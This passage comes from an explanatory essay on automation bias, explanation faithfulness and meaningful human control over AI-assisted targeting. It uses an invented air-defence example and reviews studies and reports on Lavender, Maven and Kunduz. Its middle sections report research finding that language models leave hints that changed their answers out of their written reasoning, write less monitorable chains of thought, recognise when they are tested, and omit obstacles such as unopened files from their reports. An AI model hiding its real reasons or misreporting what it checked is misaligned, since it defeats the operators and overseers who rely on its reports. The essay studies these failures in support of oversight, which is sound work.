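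Fok and Weld classify this as a form of cognitive forcing, because the person has to stay active to reach a decision. They think it may reduce fixation on the first answer, but note that cognitive forcing takes time and effort. Their maze example gives another reason it might work. In it, people must decide which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. Fok and Weld predict that drawing a route to the recommended exit will not help much, since the viewer still has to find the other routes. They conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would make the comparison easy, but this depends on the AI drawing all three routes correctly.

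An experiment by Bansal and colleagues nearly tests this idea, but it still showed people the AI's recommendation. In one version of the tasks, people saw evidence for the AI's two most likely answers, such as the positive and negative words in a review. When the AI was unsure, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with its recommendation less often than people who saw evidence only for the AI's choice, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. The evidence may have made them doubt the AI without showing them which answer was right. Fewer people also found the explanations useful when they covered both answers.

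Counterfactual explanations have also had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people in some studies felt better informed and spent more time considering the recommendation, but another study found no such benefit and suggested that counterfactuals only added to mental workload.

Evaluative AI would also depend on which options the designer included. A system with no category for a friendly jet with a broken transponder could not list evidence that an aircraft was one. Its screen might look balanced while leaving out the possibility that mattered most. An operator under fire has less time to weigh two columns of evidence than a doctor planning next week's treatment, so a design that suits the doctor may be dangerous for the operator.

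### Do language models change the picture?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to verify the answer independently.

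Language models can cite sources for their answers, which seems to be what Fok and Weld want. A citation makes an answer easier to verify only if the source is reliable and the reader can tell what it supports. Otherwise, it may just make the answer look more authoritative. When physicians in the dermatology experiment gave up a right answer after wrong advice, they had usually judged that a citation supported the model's answer.

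After a source is found, someone still has to check it. Huang, Xiao and Wang had a search program look for the origins of 18 figures in 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports. It ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. But the researchers distinguish finding a page from verifying the figure in a table on it. A link to the exact cell would save an accountant more work than a link to the page. Similarly, an air-defence operator would benefit more from seeing the last transponder query than a complete radar log.

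Being able to ask follow-up questions may help too. In two of the experiments on Fok and Weld's list, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts. An interactive explanation led to complementary performance in one, but a fixed written explanation did not in the other. The experiments may have differed in other ways, so this is only a hint. Fok and Weld also note that interactive explanations take more time and effort, and can reinforce a person's existing biases. For example, someone who already thinks the object is a missile may ask only for more reasons to think so.

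Researchers know much less about explanations of recommended *actions*. In their 2025 survey of AI for data analysis, Ziadeh and Knoche found no study of whether a conversational AI should explain why it suggests an action. Such a study would be more relevant to a recommendation to fire than another test of whether people can label a review correctly.

### Does it matter who asks?

An operator who asks "why not a friendly aircraft?" has already thought of an alternative, and the answer can help with that specific doubt. An explanation that appears automatically may instead reassure someone who had no doubts. This is a reason to expect "why not" questions to work better than the explanations in most of these experiments. But the operators who most need an answer are those who accept the label without a second thought, and they won't ask for one.

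The meal experiment gives only indirect evidence about this. Making people click to see the AI's advice worked about as well as making them wait or answer first. However, the click revealed the advice and the explanation together, so it was not a request for reasons. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed explanations automatically because they thought drone missions were too urgent for people to have to ask for them. A compromise would be to show one piece of contrary evidence with each "hostile" label, such as an expected friendly flight, and let the operator ask for more.

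Knowledge affects what people ask and how they can use the answer. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, but only someone who knows that transponders break will see "no valid reply" as a warning. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts depend less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the system works in general. Experienced operators may therefore learn more from training on the system's weak points than from explanations during an engagement. New operators need explanations more, but are less able to notice what is missing from them.

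No experiment described here both let working operators ask "why not?" and counted the machine errors they caught. Most participants were online workers. The drone experts watched recordings, so they could not question the system or take control. The positive results from mazes and simulated vehicles make it plausible that a short answer pointing to independent evidence would help an air-defence crew. They do not show how often a crew would ask, or how many good recommendations it would refuse as a result.

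Exercises with planted false alerts could answer these questions too, if researchers randomly gave crews the label alone, the label with the raw data, or the label with the raw data and a way to ask "why not?". They would need to record wrong approvals, wrong refusals and how many seconds each decision took. Without the crews that get raw data but no explanations, researchers couldn't tell whether a crew that caught more errors after learning "no valid reply" would have done just as well with a light that showed the transponder was silent.

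## Does the system's answer give its real reasons?

An answer to "why hostile?" can expose a mistake in the computer's reasoning only if it describes that reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warned researchers not to confuse the two, and argued that people's ratings of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness. Someone who has to ask why the computer chose a label doesn't know what produced it, so they can judge only whether the answer sounds right.

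### Checking the wrong thing

Suppose that the air-defence computer also looks up where each track first appeared in a database of enemy launch sites. A friendly jet first shows up on the radar above a place that the database lists as a launch site. Friendly troops captured the site last week, but nobody has removed the entry. The computer calculates

score = (speed − 250) ÷ 50 + 3 × site

where "site" is 1 if the track began at a listed site and 0 if it didn't. The label is "hostile missile" if the score is above 1.5, and "unknown" otherwise. The jet is flying at 300 metres per second, so it scores 1 + 3 = 4.

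The operator asks why. A separate program turns the computer's results into a readable answer: the object is flying at 300 metres per second, too fast for an airliner. This is true and sounds like a good reason. The operator calls the neighbouring battery, whose radar shows the same speed, and approves the shot with more confidence.

The call took a quarter of the minute and checked a reading that was correct. If the answer had cited the launch site and the date when someone last confirmed it, the operator could have asked headquarters about the site instead. The unfaithful answer did more harm to a careful operator than to a lazy one, because the careful operator followed it up and was reassured.

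### Change an input and run it again

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the factor it cites and see whether the decision changes. Then they change a factor it doesn't cite. For the jet, the results are:

| Change to the input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Hostile missile |
| Speed falls from 300 to 200 metres per second | 2 | Hostile missile |
| The launch-site entry is gone | 1 | Unknown |

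The label stays the same after a large change in speed but changes when the entry is removed, so the explanation left out the factor that mattered most. Speed does have some effect. At 150 metres per second the score would be 1 and the label would change, but a working radar is very unlikely to report double the true speed.

Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. If the jet were flying at 350 metres per second, it would score 5. Removing the entry would lower the score to 2, and slowing the jet to 250 metres per second would lower it to 3, but neither change alone would alter the label. A tester might conclude that neither factor mattered, although changing both would lower the score to zero. To catch such cases, the software also has to change factors in pairs. For 20 inputs, that means 20 single changes and 190 pairs, which is quick for a simple classifier but slow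 for a large language model that needs several runs of each.

The test also shows only which inputs the decision depends on. An explanation could name the right input and still describe its role wrongly. For example, it could understate the role of the launch site by saying that the decision was based on speed and that the launch site gave only minor support.

### Which explanations deserve more trust?

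A rule trace, like the ones MYCIN printed, deserves the most trust because it records the computation that produced the label, so it lists only rules that the computer used. It can still mislead an operator about the inputs. For example, "The track began at a launch site" accurately reports a condition that the rule tested, but doesn't show that the information came from an old database entry. The explanations can also stop matching the rules if programmers write the two separately and then update only the rules.

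Many classifiers are too complicated to produce a readable trace. Designers sometimes fit a simpler model to the classifier's output and present that model's reasons. Suppose most past tracks from listed launch sites were also fast. The rule "hostile if faster than 280 metres per second" might then match the classifier on 95 tracks in 100. It would also match on the friendly jet, and would give speed as the reason. The fact that two models give the same label is therefore weak evidence that they do so for the same reasons.

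In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to using such approximations for high-stakes decisions at all. Rudin points out that a perfectly faithful approximation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An imperfect one is wrong about some decisions, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, and disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. The argument is strong when the inputs are a few readings such as speed and altitude. It is harder to apply to pictures, because no short rule over millions of pixels will find a school in a satellite image.

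Software often explains an image classifier's answer with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the answer most. Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing what a trained classifier had learned with random numbers. A map that reflected the classifier's reasons should have changed completely. Several methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map as before, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Such a map looks excellent to a human reader because it outlines an aircraft neatly, but it would look just as good if the classifier had learned nothing about aircraft.

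Heat maps have also exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. The heat map highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in the training data. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The heat map alone only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, and this test confirmed it.

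Even a faithful heat map shows which part of the image the classifier relied on, but not which features of that part it used. A bright patch over an aircraft's wing could mean that the classifier used the wing's shape, its colour or its shadow.

A language model's account of its own reasoning deserves the least trust without further tests, although it is usually the easiest to read. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. These steps can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but the model can also reach its answer in ways the steps do not show.

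Researchers can test whether the written steps matter by changing them. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on the faithfulness of reasoning models, describes a study of Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has put a mistake in a crucial step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The earlier work the paper reviews suggests that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. An air-defence crew can therefore learn very little from a good result on arithmetic problems about whether a system gives its real reasons for labelling a track.

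### Do language models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers can also test this by planting a cause for the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another put the answer in data attached to the question, and a third presented it as information obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

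Across six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. On the harder of two sets of questions, the rate was 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for R1 than on the easier set. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Some that left it out contained a detailed argument for the hinted answer, as if the model had worked it out from the question.

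In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The same problem can arise in any system that learns from examples. If old database entries usually predict the right label, training will teach a model to use them but won't teach it to report that it did.

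Chua and Evans got a more favourable figure in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). When a cue changed R1's answer, R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. They too found that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, but as *Lie to Me* notes, they tested only cues that appealed to someone's opinion. Such cues may be easier to acknowledge than hidden data, and the old database entry for the air-defence track is more like hidden data.

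An omission in these experiments isn't necessarily a lie. People also leave out real influences on their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A human officer's account of why a track looked hostile may be no more faithful than a model's. An operator still has good reason to treat the two differently, because the operator can ask a colleague where they looked, and years of working together show which of the colleague's reasons hold up.

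A stronger objection is that the hints were too easy. A model can copy an answer from a hint without thinking, so it has nothing to write down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' chains of thought nearly always showed the decoding. On this view, written reasoning is fairly trustworthy when the task is so hard that the model needs to write the steps down.

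That condition covers fewer tasks as models improve. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on mathematics problems without letting it write out any steps. It could solve problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far worse. A trained person can label a single track from a handful of readings in less than a minute, so a model this capable could presumably do it without writing anything down. Its explanation might still be faithful, but it would not need to write out its real reasoning to label the track.

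OpenAI has reported the same trend in its own models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they don't show how often it leaves out a reason when an ordinary user asks for one. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a model can behave better than an older one even though its written reasoning reveals less about why it acts as it does.

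The operator may not see the chain of thought, because many products show only a final answer or a summary. One study reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that models' internal reasoning may be more faithful than the output users see. The paper also describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning. A chain of thought that is true but leaves out a key factor, as the answer about the jet's speed did, can look faithful and still be hard to monitor.

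The 25% and 39% figures come from models that are well out of date, and newer models may do better or worse on the same questions. The results still show that a fluent, detailed and relevant account can leave out what changed the answer. Anyone who wants to use a current model in a battery would have to repeat the test on it, with old database entries and missing replies as the hints.

### Obstacles that the model leaves out

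A system can also mislead an operator about what it managed to check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

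Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the similar scores. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as such recognition becomes more common. If so, the omissions might be more frequent in ordinary use than in the tests. But they might also be less frequent, because test designers deliberately include obstacles.

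For the air-defence operator, such an omission could be worse than a bad explanation. Suppose the operator asks a language model to compare the track with the list of friendly flights due back. The file doesn't open, and the model reports that it found no matching flight. Every word is true. Suppose also that there was a 30% chance that the object was a friendly jet, that the list includes 95% of friendly jets, and that it never matches a missile. A real search that found nothing would cut the chance of a friendly jet to about 2%:

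(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.02

If the file never opened, the chance is still 30%. The operator reads the same sentence in both cases.

The program that opens files can log which ones the model opened, when, and with what result, without relying on the model's account. If the screen showed "flight list: 0 records read" next to the model's answer, the operator would know that the search had failed. Instructions to report obstacles also help, but the Codex result shows only that they reduce the omissions, and the log doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions.

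### Is an unfaithful answer still useful?

Perhaps operators don't need the system's real reasons. If an explanation is helpful only when it lets a person verify the answer, as Fok and Weld argue, it can help by pointing to good evidence, even if the system didn't use that evidence. Suppose the computer labels the jet hostile because of the old launch-site entry, but a language model explains that the object sent no transponder reply. Although that wasn't the real reason, it leads the operator to check the list of flights, find a jet due home, and hold fire, so the crew survives.

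This is a good defence of answers that give independent evidence of what the object is. It fails when the evidence given would be the same whether or not the label was right, as with the jet's speed.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how much a faithful explanation can help. Suppose a computer mislabels 100 friendly jets because of old entries, which are one of the four inputs it uses, and the operator has time to check only one input per jet. If the explanation names the entry in 40 cases and the operator always checks the input it names, the operator can discover the fault in those 40 cases, compared with about 25 if they picked an input at random. An explanation that named the entry in only 25 cases would be no better than a random pick. It could possibly be worse, because an operator who has confirmed the stated reason may think the job is done, while one who picks at random knows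 that three inputs remain unchecked.

Unfaithful answers also do harm after the engagement. A crew that hears "too fast for an airliner" every day will learn to be wary of labels on fast jets, even though the weak point is a neglected database. If the crew shoots down a friendly jet, engineers who believe the recorded explanation may adjust the speed threshold and leave the old database entry in place. Evidence about the object isn't enough for engineers, because they need the real reason to repair the system.

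The defence doesn't help with omissions, because an operator can't check evidence that nobody has mentioned. The screen could list every input with its date, but reading a long list would take too much of the minute. A counterfactual explanation would be a better use of the time. For the jet, it could be one line saying that without the launch-site entry, last confirmed in March, the label would be "unknown". This is easy to produce when the classifier has a few separate inputs. When a language model's input is a ten-page intelligence report, someone has to choose which sentences to remove or change, and they will miss the effect of any sentence they don't think to test.

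## When do checking and questioning give an operator control?

An operator can have accurate radar data and a truthful answer to "why hostile?" and still have no influence on whether the battery fires. The data may arrive too late, or the commander may have made clear that nobody is to hold fire. Such an operator lacks meaningful human control, which means having enough information, time and power over a system to determine what it does and to answer for it. The campaign group Article 36 brought the term into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, as Bode and Watts (2021) recount in *Meaning-less Human Control*.

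### Four conditions

An approval gives operators control only if they would have refused had the machine been wrong. In the air-defence battery, that requires four things:

1. The operator gets true information about the track, and at least some of it doesn't depend on the computer's own conclusion.
2. The operator understands what that information means for the label.
3. The operator has time to use it before the missile leaves the launcher.
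4. The operator has the power to refuse, and doesn't expect punishment for a reasonable refusal.

In the earlier example of the friendly jet with the dead transponder, removing any one of these conditions can lead the operator to approve the shot. If both batteries' radars draw on the same faulty feed, a diligent operator confirms a dive that never happened and approves. If the data are right but nobody has taught the operator that transponders break, "no reply" looks like proof of hostility. If the list of friendly flights takes 40 seconds to open and only 30 remain, the operator has to decide without it. An operator who finds the jet on the list may still approve if the last officer to hold fire lost a promotion over it. The official record would not distinguish between these four cases, since each would show that a person approved the shot.

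Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. If each of the four conditions held in 80% of engagements, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice, a heavy attack probably causes several to fail at once. That would raise the share of engagements in which all four hold, but it would concentrate the failures in the battles where control matters most.

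Comparing how often operators approve right and wrong recommendations shows whether approval has become a formality. Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time. If an operator approves 99% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong, 10% of the approved ones are still wrong. If the operator instead approves 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the share of approved recommendations that are wrong falls to about 2.3%. The overall approval rate is a poor guide, because 99% would be excellent if the machine were wrong 1% of the time and the operator refused exactly those cases.

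Published lists of conditions overlap with these four. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, asks that a person know the situation around the target, notice changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop it quickly. Bode and Watts want operators to understand the situation and how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choices. Both lists include the ability to abort an attack, but neither includes protection for an operator who does so.

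### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey also sorts weapons by how much control they leave to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adopt this scale with small changes, but they think one rule for all weapons would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's verdict |
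|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Required by default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Required by default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Allowed for targets planned in advance, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
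| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Allowed for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's argument starts from how people think when they think fast and automatically. They settle on one answer, invent intentions to fit it, and overlook what evidence is missing. For example, they may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter until they look around and see the wolf hunting his goats. Slow, deliberate thinking could correct the mistake, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it. Sharkey thinks approval at level 3 invites automation bias. Sharkey also has a legal objection to level 4, where the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, because this undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the laws of war.

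The invented battery works at level 3, and the Patriot's ten-second veto was level 4, so Sharkey's scheme would rule out both. That would be hard to accept in air defence, where a crew that deliberated over every incoming missile might not survive. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a veto for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets.

Their exception for planned targets is less convincing. They would accept mere approval at the time of the attack because people already chose the target during planning. But a fixed site on an old list, such as the school in Minab, could qualify, so the exception also needs a rule about how recently someone must have checked the site.

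### The missile-retargeting experiment

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 is an experiment on the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was planning a version that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether a computer should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared.

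In one study, 64 university students trained for about an hour and a half, then each received two scenarios on paper. A chart listed the missiles, the targets and the time left to redirect each missile. In one scenario, circles on the chart also showed the computer's ranking of the possible missiles, with a darker circle for a better fit. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that made the computer's recommendation wrong and that its algorithm could not take into account.

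Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 40 experiments).

This is weak evidence for rejecting level 3, because the students chose among ranked options, which is closer to Sharkey's level 2. The result fits Sharkey's separate warning that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list. Approving a single recommendation could well be worse, but the students didn't do that. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, with or without the computer's advice. Cummings and Guerlain write that their accuracy tests do not establish cause and effect.

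Their design decision is more useful than the statistics. In the next prototype, the computer would find every missile that could reach the new target, a tedious search that needs no judgment, but would not recommend one. They also cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing. Accurate advice helped pilots, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those given none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show people the situation rather than tell them what to do. Evaluative AI, which presents evidence without a recommendation, follows the same principle.

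### Weak and strong automation bias

Even an operator who meets all four conditions may follow the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways this happens. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person follows the machine despite having attended to that evidence.

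Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as close to complacency, and as a form of negligence when the stakes are high. They argue that strong bias, in which the operator defers to the machine as a higher authority than the evidence, interferes with the operator's ability to act as an independent agent and with the duty to exercise human judgment.

A wrong approval alone doesn't show whether the operator checked other information first. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. These figures don't show how many of the pilots had read the other instruments before shutting down the engine.

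Making the evidence easier to see helps mainly with weak bias. For strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction with a "reflection machine", which prompts people to reconsider their decision, and a "defeater", which is a reason to doubt the machine's output. Both resemble cognitive forcing, which reduced but did not eliminate agreement with wrong advice in the experiment on meals.

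### How much time does a review take?

Suppose that a proper review of one target takes 30 minutes. In that time, a reviewer might read the source records, find a recent satellite picture, and ask why the system chose the building. Reviewing 1,000 targets, about as many as Maven reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war, would then take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. With a fixed staff, the time for each target is

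minutes per target = reviewers × minutes in a shift ÷ targets

| Reviewers working one eight-hour shift | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 9.6 minutes |
| 63 | 30 minutes |

A team of twenty is realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American army corps used Maven and twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Even if all twenty only reviewed targets, they would have less than ten minutes for each. Software can double the number of targets with almost no extra work, but people then need twice as many hours to review them equally well.

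A large military could staff sixty-three shifts. Spread over the month before an attack, they would take about two reviewers a day. But an early review can go out of date, so someone would have to check each target again just before the strike. At three minutes per target, that would add 50 hours on the day, or just over six shifts. A commander who says there was no time to review 1,000 fixed targets may therefore mean that nobody assigned the staff in advance. Targets that move or appear suddenly are different, because nobody can review them a month early.

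### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known reports of reviews this short concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reports, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched. At one point, it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Intelligence officers reportedly knew it was only 90% accurate.

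The reports came from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man.

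On this account, officers skipped both remedies that matter most for this kind of system. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while checking them for 30 minutes each would take 18,500 hours. Confirming that a target was male could catch few mistakes. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list were not militants. If 95% of those people were men, the check would remove 185 women and leave 3,515 men wrongly listed.

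The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military describes the system as a tool for managing intelligence that outputs only correlations in the data. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, and attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

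Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. Lavender may only have gathered data, as the military says, in which case the crucial question is whether analysts vetted each name before it went to those who carried out the strike. The statement that analysts *must* do so describes a rule, and officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a review. But the officers are unnamed, Fortune could not verify their claims, and nobody has published records of how long reviews took. The evidence is good enough to take rushed approvals seriously, but it doesn't establish how common they were.

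If the 20-second reviews did happen, automation bias may be the wrong name for them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the reviewers had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system. RUSI thinks the likely causes were a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Better on-screen explanations would have done little to reduce the pressure or the fatigue.

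### The power to refuse

Soldiers do not always defer to machines when they are free to refuse. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. The participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

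A reader of Schneier's post wondered whether people behaved differently because researchers were watching. They may have, but a more basic difference is that participants in an experiment have no queue of thousands of names and no commander waiting for more targets. The same officer could be sceptical of an algorithm in the experiment and approve its output in seconds during a war. If so, workload and pressure would affect approvals more than the officer's attitude to AI. Reduced aversion may also not have been an improvement, since accepting more recommendations helps only if the additional ones are right.

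An operator can question an attack without having the power to stop it. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) recalls the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. One of the aircraft's crew had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. This answer only repeated the assumption that the crew member was questioning.

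A classifier could easily fall into the same circular reasoning if it received "Taliban compound" as an input and used it to label everyone inside, although Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to reason this way. The crew needed an independent description of the building, and permission to hold fire until they had it.

Organisations can test whether operators have the power to refuse a machine's recommendation by looking at what happened to those who did. If nobody has ever refused, or if only those who refused had to justify themselves, most operators will conclude that they are expected to approve. Under a fairer rule, operators would give the same short justification for either decision, and the organisation would judge a refusal by the evidence available at the time, even if the object turned out to be a missile.

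### Control by people who are not at the console

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for control, neither of which requires someone to press a button. Under the *tracking* condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

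The battery that mislabels jets with silent transponders fails the tracking condition. Its commanders have an overriding reason not to shoot down their own aircraft, and transponders can break, but neither consideration changes the label. An approval button leaves the labeling rule as it was, so adding one fixes the combined system of computer and operator only if the operator notices what the rule misses.

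Tracing can fail even when many people take part. The engineers may understand the rule but not know where the battery will operate. The commander may know the area but not the rule, and the operator may know neither. In that case, no one person knows enough to answer for the shot. An organisation could meet the tracing condition by making a named officer learn the system's known weaknesses and decide where and when crews may use it.

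If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the commanders who accepted a level of confidence controlled the system more than the officers who approved each name. Tracing would then lead to the commanders, and investigators who looked only at the last approval would miss them.

Machines can also weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing depends on. Cummings calls this a moral buffer. The interface distances people from the consequences of their actions, and they come to feel that the computer decided. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but a doctor could use its output to avoid feeling responsible for turning off life support. In a battery, the operator might feel that the computer chose the target while the commander points to the operator's approval, and neither would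 feel answerable for the result.

### What laws and standards require

The 2016 draft from IEEE recommends that operators be able to question a weapon, and it calls for logs of who used the system and what they authorised. It also raises the neglected problem of how long an approval lasts. If an operator approves a target several minutes after the request, the situation may have changed. It may also be unclear whether the approval covers repeated attacks. For the air-defence battery, a sensible rule would cancel an approval if the track levelled off before launch.

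Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2012 text, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2023 revision kept that phrase. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and the word "appropriate" lets the military decide how much judgment a situation needs.

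The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. (That safeguard would be weaker than it sounds if both looked at the same poor photograph.)

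The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would apply to some hospital decision aids but not to the battery. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

For weapons, governments have mostly made political commitments. Kahn and colleagues describe a declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, which urges states to train personnel to understand such systems and mitigate automation bias. They also quote a provisional text of May 2025 from the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under which states would "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Neither text is binding law. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to go further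 and require designs that show operators why the machine suggests an action.

These texts deal mainly with information, understanding and the technical ability to intervene. None sets a minimum time for a decision or protects an operator from punishment for a reasonable refusal. An operator could therefore have a clear display, a "why?" button and a stop button, but only 20 seconds to make each decision and a quota to meet.

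### Does human review make weak control look acceptable?

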